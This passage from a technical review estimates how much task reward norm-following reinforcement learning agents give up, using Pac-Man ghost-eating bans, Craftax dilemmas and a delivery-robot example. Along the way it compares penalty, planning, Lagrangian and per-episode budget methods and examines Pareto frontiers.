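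The penalty of 1,637 is about eight times the bonus for a ghost, but the flat part of the curve suggests that it didn't inflate the 42% by making the agents too cautious. If it had, a larger penalty should have lowered the score further. Any weight on the flat part produces much the same agent, so the exact figure of 1,637 has no special meaning. The same was true in the travelling merchant game, where the team's search returned different weights from the minimum ones computed in 2025, but the merchant learned the same policy.

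The older study found a much more abrupt change. Noothigattu and colleagues varied a setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how much weight their agent gave the ban relative to the score. The agent ate many ghosts at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22. It switched between two already trained policies, one that played for points and one that avoided eating ghosts, based only on the distance to the nearest scared ghost, so it had few ways to balance the score against the ban. An agent that learns a new policy for each penalty can, for example, skip distant ghosts and still eat nearby ones.

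The search program ranked the weights by a single number:

ζ = (mean score ÷ 1,795) + the sum over norms of *b*<sup>rank</sup> × (1 − violations ÷ maximum violations),

where *b* is the multiplier from the softer ranking described earlier, set at 10 in the main experiments. For the vegan norm alone, with a rank of 1 and at most four violations, one ghost fewer per game adds 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 to ζ. Raising the score would have to add about 4,490 points to match that, which is two and a half times the maximum score (calculated here). The program would accept a loss of 45 points per game to save one ghost in every hundred games. So the 42% is the cost of nearly perfect compliance, and the paper's choice of *b* had already ruled out any cheaper compromise.

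### How strictly to rank two norms

The value of *b* matters more when there are two norms. The team tested this by ranking the hungry norm above the vegetarian norm. An agent can obey both by eating the blue ghost early, but the orange ghost is sometimes closer.

They recalculated ζ for many values of *b* and found the best weights for each one, using only weights they had already tried, so they didn't need to train new agents. As *b* increased, the agents with the best weights met the hungry deadline slightly more often, ate many more orange ghosts and scored higher.

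The pattern follows from the formula. Suppose an agent can miss the deadline once and eat the orange ghost twice. Avoiding one missed deadline then adds *b*² to ζ, and avoiding one orange ghost adds *b* ÷ 2, so a missed deadline counts as much as eating 2*b* orange ghosts. That is 20 ghosts when *b* is 10 and 200 when it is 100 (calculated here). When *b* is 100, a tiny improvement on the deadline norm is enough to justify ignoring the orange ghost norm almost completely.

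The score rises because the agent earns 200 points for each orange ghost it eats. Under a stricter ranking, the agent gives up less reward in this game because it breaks the less important norm more often. The scores alone don't show these violations, so someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the stricter ranking had no downside.

### Whether ghost points should count

A critic could object that points for a forbidden act were never a legitimate part of the task, so an agent loses nothing that matters by giving them up. Economists have had a similar argument about crime. In 1968, Gary Becker included offenders' gains in calculating how severely society should punish. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on what a person gains from murder, rape or arson.

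If ghost points don't count, the unconstrained DQN agent scores 748 and the vegan agent 867, so the ban raises the score by 16%. When ghost points are included, the ban lowers it by 42%.

The best reason to count ghost points is that they measure the temptation to eat ghosts. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham argued that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, because the temptation grows with the profit. Likewise, the minimum penalty weight depends on how many points the agent gains by eating ghosts. If designers left those points out, they would conclude that Pac-Man has no reason to eat ghosts and needs no penalty, and their agent would then eat nearly four per game.

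Bentham added that a punishment has to be larger if it comes late. The vegan penalty arrives in the same step as the 200 points for eating a ghost, so discounting shrinks both by the same factor. The hungry penalty arrives only when the score reaches 100, possibly long after the agent passed up a ghost, so it has to be larger to have the same effect.

The 200 points for eating a ghost can count fully as task reward without implying that eating ghosts is acceptable, provided task reward and morality are scored separately. Knoks and Slavkovik treat an agent's self-interest and morality as separate standards, each with its own reward function, so the best action by one standard may be wrong by the other. They criticise a 2019 version of the older Pac-Man study for blurring the two. Its ghost-avoiding policy was trained on a single reward that combined small bonuses for food and winning with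 a large penalty for eating ghosts. In their view, that leaves no principled basis for calling the policy's behaviour moral or immoral.

The objection matters when someone wants to know how useful a compliant agent would be. If the job is to clear the maze and survive, the vegan agent does it better, which the 42% figure doesn't show. The 621-point loss is the relevant figure for setting a penalty, but the 119-point gain is a better measure of how well the agent does the job.

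This split works in Pac-Man because the game awards points for eating ghosts separately, but not every game allows it. A speeding car is rewarded for saving time, and time saved by speeding counts the same as time saved by taking a shorter route. The merchant's wood is somewhere in between, because most of its value comes later, when the merchant legally sells it at the market.

Even in Pac-Man, the split is only a tally of points, so it can't prove that avoiding ghosts caused the better play. A third agent, trained with neither the norm nor the 200-point bonus, would help to settle this. If it also scored about 867 without ghost points, chasing ghosts for the bonus would explain the unconstrained agent's extra losses. If it scored less, the vegan agent would be learning something useful from the penalty, perhaps to keep away from ghosts whether they are scared or not.

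## Separating the cost of a norm from the cost of the method that enforces it

A norm limits how much task reward any agent can earn while obeying it, and a poor enforcement method can reduce that reward further. Pac-Man is the best place to separate the two losses, because researchers have tested many methods there on the same few norms.

### Four agents under the same two norms

Neufeld and colleagues compared their penalty-trained agents with two other methods. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) introduced policy fixes, in which a planner corrects an agent's moves. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) built such corrections into the agent's training. The figures below for these two methods come from the OFTEN-DEEPRL paper.

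| Method | Vegan score | Wins | Violations per game | Vegetarian score | Wins | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, DQN | 869 | 93% | 0.009 | 1,214 | 90% | 0.053 |
| Penalties, PPO | 839 | 89% | 0.005 | 963 | 88% | 0.024 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 825 | 89% | 0.06 | 1,139 | 88% | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | 793 | 88% | 0.19 | 900 | 74% | 0.05 |

Under the vegan norm, which bans eating ghosts, the best and worst scores are only 76 points apart. The best method gives up 621 points, so most of the loss seems to come from the norm.

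The vegetarian norm, which protects one of the two ghosts, gives a very different result. Scores differ by up to 314 points between methods, more than the 276-point cost measured with the best method. A team that had tested only policy fixes would have estimated the cost at about 590 points, or 40% of the unconstrained DQN agent's score, instead of 19% (calculated here). The 40% assumes that policy fixes started from an equally good unconstrained agent, but the comparison doesn't include that agent's score.

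Stricter compliance can't explain the 314-point difference, because DQN and policy fixes break the vegetarian norm almost equally often. Dying instead of winning lowers the score by 1,000 points, so a win rate 16 percentage points lower accounts for roughly 159 points, about half the difference (calculated here, assuming that every game not won ends in death). The rest must come from eating fewer permitted ghosts, missing food or taking extra steps.

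Under the vegan norm, agents with policy fixes comply less than DQN agents. They eat about 20 times as many ghosts, which adds 38 points per game to their score. Excluding ghost points from both methods' scores widens DQN's lead from 76 points to about 113.

The penalty method probably benefited more from tuning. At the training speed that Neufeld and colleagues report, their search for the vegetarian norm's penalty weight would take about 1,250 hours on one processor core (calculated here). They also say that their agents trained on more game steps than the rivals did. However, the planning methods need much more computation per step, and they need a model of how the game works, which the penalty method does not.

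### How the planning methods work

Adam and Eiter designed policy fixes for a trained agent that is found to be breaking a norm. Retraining takes time, so a planner chooses the agent's moves in the meantime. At each step, the planner receives the state of the game and the agent's ranking of the available actions. It considers sequences of the next *k* moves and checks each one against every way the ghosts could move. The basic version picks the sequence with the smallest worst-case penalty for violations and breaks ties in favour of the agent's preferences. The Pac-Man version weighs penalties and preferences together, with violations counting for more. The agent makes the first move of the plan, and then the planner starts again. Adam and Eiter wrote the planner in answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver searches for the best one.

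OFTEN-DEEPRL ("on-the-fly teaching of ethical norms to deep reinforcement learning agents") uses the same kind of planning to find small changes to the agent's decisions that keep it within the norms, but makes those changes part of what the neural network learns. This slows each training step, but the agent can learn to stop chasing forbidden ghosts, whereas an agent under policy fixes keeps heading for them until the planner intervenes. Both methods handle only norms that apply at every step, so neither could enforce the hungry norm, which requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.

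Comparing the two methods shows the benefit of learning from the corrections. OFTEN-DEEPRL scores 240 points more than policy fixes under the vegetarian norm and 32 more under the vegan norm, with fewer violations under both.

The loss also depends on how far the planner searches. Adam and Eiter tested policy fixes in a 28-by-27 maze with four ghosts, where their unconstrained agent scored 2,581. To save time, the planner ignores everything beyond a set distance from Pac-Man. When it planned one move ahead and considered only what was within three squares, the vegan agent scored 2,014 and won 76% of its games. With six moves and five squares, the agent scored 2,212, won 88% and ate fewer than half as many ghosts. The loss fell from 567 points to 369, so about a third of the original loss came from short-sighted planning (calculated here).

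### When two norms conflict

The largest gap between methods appeared when Neufeld and colleagues combined the hungry norm with the vegan norm. An agent can't reach 100 points without breaking one of these norms. The hungry norm ranks higher, so the agent should eat one ghost early and then leave the others alone.

| Algorithm | Score | Games won | Games with a missed deadline | Ghosts eaten per game |
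|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 909 | 82% | 4% | 1.03 |
| DQN | 44 | 18% | 41% | 0.09 |

The PPO agent follows the ranking almost exactly, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. The DQN agent mostly spares the ghosts but breaks the hungry norm. The scores therefore come from agents that break different norms, and a reader who cared only about ghosts might prefer DQN.

Comparing total violations doesn't help. DQN averages 0.50 per game against PPO's 1.07, but the published breakdown implies that DQN broke neither norm in about half its games (calculated here). In those games it never ate a ghost and never reached 100 points, so it either died early or stalled. It seems certain that DQN stalled in some games, because its average score would have been below zero if every game it failed to win had ended in death.

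In a further experiment, Neufeld and colleagues added a third norm, which requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. An extra norm can't raise the best attainable score, because an agent could play the same way without it. Yet DQN's score rose from 44 to 856, and it missed the deadline in only 12% of games. At least 812 points of its earlier loss must therefore have come from the way it learned rather than from the norms. PPO also improved, from 909 to 1,030.

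DQN may have performed poorly partly because the team chose the penalty weights using PPO and reused them for DQN. But DQN had already performed much worse than PPO in preliminary runs with hand-set weights.

Smaller differences in compliance can also reverse a comparison. When the team combined the hungry and vegetarian norms and tried an alternative set of weights, PPO scored 1,200 and DQN 1,182. Both missed the deadline in 7–8% of games, but PPO ate 0.34 forbidden ghosts per game and DQN only 0.05. The extra ghosts earned PPO about 58 points, more than its 18-point lead, so scores like these are comparable only at equal compliance.

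### Earlier methods

The 2018 policy orchestration study by Noothigattu and colleagues conveyed the norm differently. Its ghost-avoiding agent had to infer the ban on eating ghosts from 100 demonstrations. Another program generated these, with a 3% chance of a random move at each step to imitate human error. The agent scored 407 points less than the unconstrained one, and this loss may therefore include the effects of imperfect teaching. The study reports only scores and ghosts eaten, so readers can't check how many games either agent lost.

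In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced the normative supervisor, a filter that uses a theorem prover to remove forbidden moves during play. If every move is forbidden, it allows the least bad one. Adam and Eiter point out that the supervisor amounts to their planner looking one move ahead.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tested the supervisor as a filter during play and as a judge that triggers penalties during training. The smaller of its two mazes measures 5 by 3 squares and has 11 food pellets and one ghost. The larger has two ghosts.

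| Use of the supervisor | Score, 5-by-3 maze | Wins | Ghosts eaten | Score, larger maze | Wins | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 69% | 0.85 | 1,546 | 91% | 1.67 |
| Penalties in training | 434 | 82% | 0.14 | 1,228 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Filter during play | 25 | 47% | 0 | 1,216 | 91% | 0.04 |
| Both | 448 | 86% | 0.001 | 1,204 | 90% | 0.02 |

In the small maze, the agent with only a filter and the agent with both forms of supervision eat practically no ghosts, but the first scores 25 and the second 448. The 423-point difference comes from imposing the norm on an agent that never learned about it. Compared with the unconstrained agent, the filtered one loses about 170 points by not eating ghosts and 219 by winning fewer games (calculated here). It probably wins fewer games because it still chases the scared ghost, and when the filter blocks the move that would eat it,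 Pac-Man is left standing next to a ghost that will soon be dangerous again.

Over 1,000 test games, the agent with both forms of supervision scores 6.5 points more than the unconstrained agent. This difference could easily be luck, since winning instead of dying can change the score of a single game by 1,000 points, so it isn't evidence that the norm improved play.

In the larger maze, the three supervised agents score within 24 points of one another. The filter lowers the score by 330 points, of which 325 are lost ghost points (calculated here), so the method itself accounts for almost none of the loss.

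Ranking the norm strictly above the game score failed completely there, because Pac-Man never left its starting position. In the small maze, the same method had exactly matched the results of weighted penalties.

The agent's inputs can also add to the reward it loses. When the 2022 study allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost in the larger maze, the penalty-trained agent kept avoiding both ghosts and scored 1,226. Its inputs counted nearby ghosts without distinguishing their colours. With a separate input for each ghost, it scored 1,424. Its inability to tell the ghosts apart therefore accounted for 198 of the 320 points it had been losing (calculated here). Neufeld and colleagues suspect that a similar problem caused PPO's low vegetarian score in 2026.

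Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming instead of the theorem prover. They compared it with the 2021 version's results over 1,000 games per norm. Under the vegan norm, the new version scored 1,217 and the old one scored 1,210.

Under the vegetarian norm, which forbade eating the blue ghost in these tests, the new version scored 1,366 and the old one 1,414. The new version ate about one forbidden ghost per 1,000 games, and the old one about ten. Hatschka and colleagues think their agent scored less because it loses a game rather than eat a forbidden ghost. If so, the 48-point difference is largely due to stricter compliance and doesn't show that the new filter works less well.

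### Why scores from different mazes don't mix

Comparing vegan scores across different mazes can make the later methods look worse than they are. The 2018 agent scored 1,269, the 2021 supervisor 1,210 and the 2026 DQN agent 869. However, an agent that eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370 in the 2018 maze and 995 in the 2026 one. This 375-point difference is nearly all of the 400-point gap between the 2018 and 2026 agents.

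Percentage losses are also hard to compare across the studies, because the unconstrained agents earned different shares of their scores from ghosts. In the larger maze of the 2022 study, ghosts supplied 22% of the agent's score. In the 2026 maze, they supplied 50% of the DQN agent's (both calculated here). The same ban therefore lowered the 2022 agent's score by about 21%, compared with 42% for the DQN agent. The 2022 agent may have been worse at hunting ghosts, since it used a simple weighted sum of features where the later agents used neural networks, or the maze may have made hunting harder. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

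The share of reward lost to policy fixes varied widely between settings. In a 20-by-11 maze, Adam and Eiter's best vegan agent scored 1,262, against 1,559 for their unconstrained agent, a loss of 19%. In the four-ghost maze, the smallest loss was 14%, and in the 2026 comparison it was about 47% measured against the DQN agent (calculated here). Adam and Eiter also tried an agent that couldn't see whether ghosts were scared. It almost obeyed the norms without any correction, so policy fixes had little to change.

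Violation counts from different mazes can sometimes support a one-sided comparison. Neufeld and colleagues note that ghosts are easier to avoid in the larger maze, where earlier vegan agents averaged 0.02 to 0.04 violations per game. Their own agents committed fewer than 0.01 per game in the smaller, harder maze, so the comparison favours their agents. Scores can't be compared this way, because the larger maze also offers more points.

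### A fair test

To estimate how much of the lost reward is due to the norm, researchers should run several methods with the same maze, inputs and unconstrained baseline, and give each method an equal tuning budget. Processor time is a reasonable measure of that budget when one method needs many games and another needs slow planning, but it doesn't account for the advantage a planner gets from a ready-made model of the game.

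For each norm, the researchers should then adjust the strictness of each method until the violation rates match. The smallest loss of reward among the methods is the best available estimate of how much reward the norm itself takes away, and any additional loss under another method is due to that method. The estimate may be too high, because a better method could reduce the loss further, or too low, if the unconstrained agent plays badly.

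The 2026 vegetarian comparison comes close to separating the cost of the norm from the cost of the method. DQN and policy fixes both commit about 0.05 violations per game, but Neufeld and colleagues trained 500 policies to choose the penalty weights and used the published score for policy fixes.

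## Tracing the frontier between reward and violations

Matching two methods at one violation rate gives one estimate of the reward cost. A frontier gives an estimate for every rate at once, so it also shows how much reward a slightly looser norm would give back. Researchers draw one in four steps:

1. Choose a range of penalty weights or violation budgets, from loose to strict.
2. Train agents at each setting.
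3. Test every agent over many episodes and plot its mean return against its mean violations.
4. Discard the dominated policies. A policy is dominated if another one does at least as well on both averages and better on one of them.

The remaining policies form the frontier, with the unconstrained agent at one end and the strictest agent at the other. The reward given up at any violation rate is the unconstrained agent's return minus the frontier's return at that rate.

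The testing in step 3 has to be separate from training. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that an agent's value estimates during learning can be noisy or biased, and recommends evaluating each policy thoroughly before choosing between them. Short tests also make the frontier look better than it is, because step 4 favours policies that scored well by chance.

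### Three policies for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot is not supposed to drive across lawns, and a designer has three policies for it.

| Policy | Mean return | Lawns crossed per run | Score at weight 4 | Score at weight 10 | Score at weight 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 4 | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| Moderate | 70 | 2 | 62 | 50 | 38 |
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

None of the three dominates another, yet no penalty weight makes Moderate the best. Moderate beats Careful only when the weight is below 5 and beats Fast only when the weight is above 15. A designer who varies the weight would therefore get Fast below 10 and Careful above 10.

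If the robot tosses a coin before each run and follows Fast on heads and Careful on tails, its mean return is 80 and it crosses two lawns on average. Moderate crosses the same number of lawns but earns 10 points less. If the robot instead follows Fast on a quarter of runs and Careful on the rest, it averages 70 points, the same as Moderate, and one lawn crossed instead of two.

Any two policies can be mixed in this way, and the mixture's averages always lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points. This makes the set convex, so its outer edge can't have a dent.

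*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the shape more exactly for tasks that run indefinitely and have finitely many states and actions. The achievable averages form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides, and each corner comes from a policy that never chooses at random. The policies at neighbouring corners differ in a single state, so an agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that discounted returns also form a convex polytope. This geometry explains why each extra unit of tolerance in the driving study saves less than the one before.

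It also explains why a weight sweep finds only corners. All policies with the same penalised score lie on a straight line whose slope is the penalty weight. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides upwards out of the achievable set. That point is a corner, unless the line is parallel to an edge. In the example, this happens at a weight of 10, where Fast, Careful and every mixture of them score 60, so the score does not determine which mixture the training algorithm finds. A designer who wants an average of exactly two lawns can set a violation budget of two, for which the best policy is the coin toss.

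A coarse sweep can also miss a corner. If Moderate earned 85 points instead of 70, it would be the best policy for weights between 7.5 and 12.5, and a designer who tried only 5 and 15 would never find it. It would also matter which policies the robot mixed, because only mixtures of neighbouring corners lie on the frontier. A coin toss between Fast and Careful would still earn 80 points at two lawns, 5 fewer than Moderate.

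### When the agent may not choose at random

Some designers won't accept choosing between policies at random. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a patient's treatment, where random choice may be unethical. Without mixtures, the robot can achieve only three combinations of reward and violations. The original Moderate policy, with its 70 points, is then on the frontier. It isn't on the convex hull, because no fixed weighting makes it best, so a weight sweep won't find it.

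An agent that keeps track of time can sometimes balance objectives without choosing actions at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example published by White in 1982, with one state, two objectives and three actions that give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a total discounted reward of 10 on each objective. Alternating between the first two gives about 15.8 on one and 14.2 on the other (calculated here). The alternating policy is deterministic, but it depends on which action came last, so a search limited to policies that use only the current state would miss it.

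The lawn example gives another reason to want Moderate. The coin-tossing robot averages two lawns per run by crossing four on half its runs and none on the rest. If the owner's rule is "never more than two on any run", Moderate always obeys it, but the coin-tossing robot breaks it on half its runs. A plot of averages puts the coin-tossing robot 10 points above Moderate and doesn't show these violations.

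### Hypervolume

Researchers often reduce a frontier to one number, its hypervolume. They pick a reference point worse than every policy on every objective, then measure the size of the region between that point and the frontier. This region contains every combination of outcomes that is better than the reference point and that at least one policy matches or beats. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

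The reference point is a return of 0 and five lawns. Careful covers a rectangle 60 points high and five lawns wide, for an area of 300. Fast adds 40 points of height over the last lawn, bringing the total to 340. Adding Moderate raises it to 360, although a robot that can choose randomly between Careful and Fast doesn't need Moderate.

If the reference point moves to ten lawns, the hypervolume without Moderate is 840. Moderate still adds 20, but this is now an increase of 2.4% instead of 5.9%. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hypervolume as a main measure and notes this sensitivity to the reference point. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* objects that hypervolume has no clear meaning for a user. Adding an extreme policy that nobody wants can raise it a lot, while adding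 a useful policy close to others can leave it almost unchanged. For readers who want to know how much reward agents give up, the gap in return between two frontiers at the same violation rate is more informative, and it is measured in points.

### Four methods in Craftax

In August 2026, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley published the most thorough frontier so far for ethical norms. Their agents play Craftax, an open-ended survival game in which a character gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. The study has three norms, which it calls dilemmas:

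- No Killing forbids killing harmless creatures.
- Sustainability forbids taking more of a resource than the rule allows.
- Proportional Force forbids striking first.

The study compares four ways of training an agent to follow norms. The simplest deducts points for violations and ends the episode. The second, a weight sweep, trains each agent with a different fixed penalty weight. The third, a Lagrangian constraint, sets a violation budget and enforces it with a penalty weight that changes during training. As intended, this weight rose only when the budget was below the unconstrained agent's violation rate. The fourth scores each episode separately against a budget.

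The researchers carried out 183 training runs, with three random seeds per setting. Each run lasted a billion steps and took about three hours on one H100 graphics processor, so all the runs together took roughly 550 hours of processor time (calculated here). Every agent used the same learning algorithm (PPO), network size and training settings. The same detectors counted every violation in every test episode, even for agents whose training episodes had ended at the first violation.

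This is close to the fair test that the Pac-Man comparisons lacked.

### How a per-episode budget works

The first three methods let good episodes offset a bad one. *A Practical Guide* distinguishes two ways to score outcomes over many episodes. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), a designer averages the outcomes and then scores the average. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the designer scores each episode and then averages the scores. ESR suits medicine because a patient cares about the result of their own treatment.

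With a fixed penalty weight, it makes no difference whether reward and violations are averaged before or after they are combined, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) accordingly treats the convex hull as a valid set of solutions for both orders. The order matters when the combined score drops sharply at a threshold.

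The fourth Craftax method uses such a cliff. Its utility, the score for a whole episode, works as follows:

1. The agent keeps running totals for the episode and sees them among its inputs, so it can tell whether it has used up its budget.
2. Each violation within the budget *k* carries a small charge, set at 1 point.
3. A violation beyond the budget makes the utility drop so far that extra task reward can't compensate.
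4. After every step, the agent's training reward is the change in utility since the previous step. These changes add up to the utility of the whole episode.
5. Training maximises the average utility over episodes.

Suppose the budget is one violation per episode, the violation within budget subtracts 1 point, and each further violation subtracts 50. Two agents both earn 35 points per episode and average one kill. The first kills once in every episode, for a utility of 34. The second kills nothing in half its episodes, for a utility of 35, and kills two creatures in the others, for a utility of −16, so it averages 9.5. A fixed penalty weight would give both agents the same average utility.

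Step 4 is exact only without discounting. The main runs used γ = 0.99, and Singh and colleagues estimate the resulting bias at up to 3 or 4 points of return. They report that the No Killing result holds with or without discounting, but the bias can be as large as some of the reward losses in the study. The per-episode agents' returns are therefore less reliable than the other agents'.

### The cost of not killing

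The unconstrained agent scores 37.1 and kills at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes, so No Killing is a binding constraint. The table shows selected agents, with percentages calculated for this report.

| Agent | Mean return | Reward cost | Episodes with a kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 37.1 | – | 95% |
| Penalty and termination | 31.8 | 5.2 (14%) | 1% |
| Per-episode budget of zero | 30.9 | 6.2 (17%) | under 1% |
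| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 2.9 (8%) | 56% |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 2.7 (7%) | 48% |
| Weight sweep, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 1.8 (5%) | 76% |

At the strictest settings, every method loses between 5.2 and 6.2 points of task reward, which Singh and colleagues summarize as about 16%. The strictest agents in the weight sweep score 30.9 to 31.0, almost the same as the strict per-episode agents. The margins of error are wide with only three seeds, but when the team retrained the strict per-episode agents from scratch on a different computing cluster, their returns were within 0.3 points of the earlier ones.

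Methods this different could easily have lost different amounts of reward unnecessarily, as they did under Pac-Man's vegetarian norm. Their similar losses here are good evidence, though not proof, that the norm itself accounts for most of the 5 to 6 points. All of the agents use the same learning algorithm and could share its weaknesses, so a better learner might find a way to survive without meat that none of them discovered.

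The agreement also holds along the rest of the frontier. Singh and colleagues argue that this was inevitable because no method can beat the best weighted policies on the averages, and that an apparent win would have suggested the competing methods were poorly tuned. Their argument only rules out results better than the frontier. A method could still have fallen well short of it, but the experiments found that none did on No Killing.

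Adding the per-episode agents to the set raised the hypervolume by 6%, from 0.0249 to 0.0264. This is consistent with a shared frontier because, as with Moderate, a new point can add area by filling a gap between two others without being better than a mixture of them.

The frontier also bends as the theory predicts, with each extra kill gaining less reward because the agents make the most rewarding kills first. If episodes are about equally long, the published violation rates imply that the Lagrangian agent kills about 0.5 creatures per episode, the weight-sweep agent 0.9 and the unconstrained agent 2.2. Moving from strict compliance to the Lagrangian agent gains roughly 7 points per extra kill, moving from there to the weight-sweep agent gains about 2.4, and moving on to the unconstrained agent gains about 1.3 (all calculated here).

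### What the averages hide

Singh and colleagues then compared three of the agents by their worst episodes. They sorted each agent's roughly 2,400 test episodes by number of kills and averaged the worst tenth.

| Agent | Mean return | Episodes with two or more kills | Mean kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
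| Weight sweep, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The last two columns are consistent. If 0.4% of episodes have two kills, the worst tenth consists of that 0.4% and another 9.6% with one kill each, for an average of 1.04 kills per episode.

The difference between the first two agents is real but small, at about 10 episodes over budget versus about 31, out of 2,400 (calculated here). The weight-sweep agent does much worse, but the comparison is uneven because some of its over-budget episodes come from a looser setting. Singh and colleagues say that its higher return makes the comparison generous to it, but on a shared frontier a higher return goes with more violations, and this agent averages nearly twice as many kills as the Lagrangian one.

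A fairer comparison uses another agent from the sweep, which returned 32.9 and averaged 1.18 kills in its worst tenth of episodes. Choosing at random between the two sweep agents, with the odds weighted appropriately, would give an average return of 34.2, the same as the per-episode agent's. At least 7% of episodes would still have two or more kills (calculated here), so the per-episode budget still has an advantage over the sweep.

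The per-episode agent also sees its running totals, which might have helped it regardless of how it was scored. The team therefore gave the same information to an agent trained with a fixed weight. That agent returned 32.5 and averaged 1.12 kills in its worst tenth, much like the ordinary sweep agent, which returned 32.9. The difference seems to come from the scoring, not the extra input.

### Two figures for the same agent

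The study reports two different values for how often the agent with a budget of one kills anything. Its table of per-episode statistics gives 48%, and its table of costs gives 56%. The table of costs also gives 48% for the Lagrangian agent, so one value may be in the wrong row.

The published standard deviations offer a weak test of whether the rate is 48% or 56%. If 0.4% of episodes have two kills, a 48% rate would give a standard deviation of 0.51 and a 56% rate would give 0.50 (calculated here). The study reports 0.50. The rates in the cost table also reproduce the other two agents' standard deviations to within 0.01. This favours 56%, though averaging over seeds could easily shift the last digit.

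Both values are far above 10%, so the worst-tenth figures are the same whichever is right, but the interpretation changes. If 56% is right, the per-episode agent kills about 56 creatures per hundred episodes and the Lagrangian agent about 49, for the same return. The per-episode agent would then kill slightly more creatures, even though it keeps to its budget more reliably.

Singh and colleagues defend per-episode limits by arguing that good conduct in one episode doesn't restore a creature harmed in another. This is a strong argument against letting averages excuse harm, but a weaker one for a budget of one death per episode, because a creature killed within the budget isn't restored either. If every death counts the same, the total is what matters, and the average measures it correctly. A per-episode limit makes most sense when harms get worse as they pile up, for instance when a small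 herd can survive losing one animal but not three, or when the same person bears every breach. For limits on quantities such as power or bandwidth, where low use on one day makes up for high use on another, they recommend averages.

The study also concludes that the per-episode guarantee does not reduce return. It did in the lawn example, where Moderate earned 10 points less than the coin toss. In Craftax, the measured loss of reward was 2.90 ± 1.06 points with the per-episode budget and 2.72 ± 1.70 with the Lagrangian constraint. With margins that wide, the true difference could be a point or more.

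### Wider budgets that bought nothing

When the team raised the per-episode budget, the agents used some of the extra room but earned nothing from it.

| Budget per episode | Mean return | Mean kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.15 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 34.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 33.24 | 2.10 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the temptation lies in the first kill. The steep start of the frontier partly supports this, but it can't be the whole explanation. An agent with a budget of four could copy the policy of an agent with a budget of one and score 34.15. If it kills more often and still earns less, either it has learned a worse policy than one available to it or the difference is noise.

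The unconstrained agent's results are further evidence that reward is available beyond the first kill. It averages about 2.2 kills, so many of its episodes would fit within a budget of four, and it scores nearly 4 points more than the agent with that budget.

The 1-point penalty for kills within the budget probably explains part of the flat result. If later kills gain only about 1.3 points each, the penalty removes most of the incentive for them. But it doesn't explain why the agent with a budget of one leaves that budget unused in around half its episodes, when a kill is worth about 2.5 points by the study's figures. That agent may be avoiding the first kill to reduce the risk of an accidental second one, which would carry a very large penalty. The discounting bias could also contribute.

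A simple check would be to start training each wider-budget agent from the trained narrower-budget agent. If return still didn't rise, the case for the first-kill explanation would be much stronger. Without that check, the three returns measure how well this method trains at each budget, but they are a poor guide to how much reward agents would regain under a looser norm.

### The other two norms

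On Sustainability, the unconstrained agent over-harvests about five units per episode. At a mean return of about 34.5, roughly 2.5 points or 7% below the unconstrained agent (calculated here), a per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, and a Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73.

This gap is much larger than on No Killing, but it is weaker evidence for the method. An extra violation gained only about 1.1 points, barely more than the 1-point penalty, so the agent had little reason to use its violation budget. The study also reports that the per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, against 55% for the Lagrangian agent. The 10% figure can't describe the same set of episodes as the reported average of 1.14 violations in the worst tenth, because that average would then be at least two. Perhaps the percentages count episodes with at least one violation.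 Averaging over very different seeds could also produce the mismatch, and one Sustainability seed did collapse in training. Moreover, a single strong penalty weight had better average results than everything else in this part of the plot.

The Proportional Force constraint wasn't binding, since the unconstrained agent struck first only about 1.4 times per 100,000 steps, or roughly once in 230 episodes (calculated here from the episode length that the No Killing figures imply). The detector uses only distance, so it also counts killing a distant archer that is already attacking as a first strike.

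One training variant, in which the team fitted the utility to a pool of episodes from trained agents instead of stating it directly, still lost some return. On Proportional Force, the fitted version scored 35.2 and the stated version 36.7. On No Killing, the two were nearly equal, at 31.1 for the fitted version and 30.9 for the stated one.

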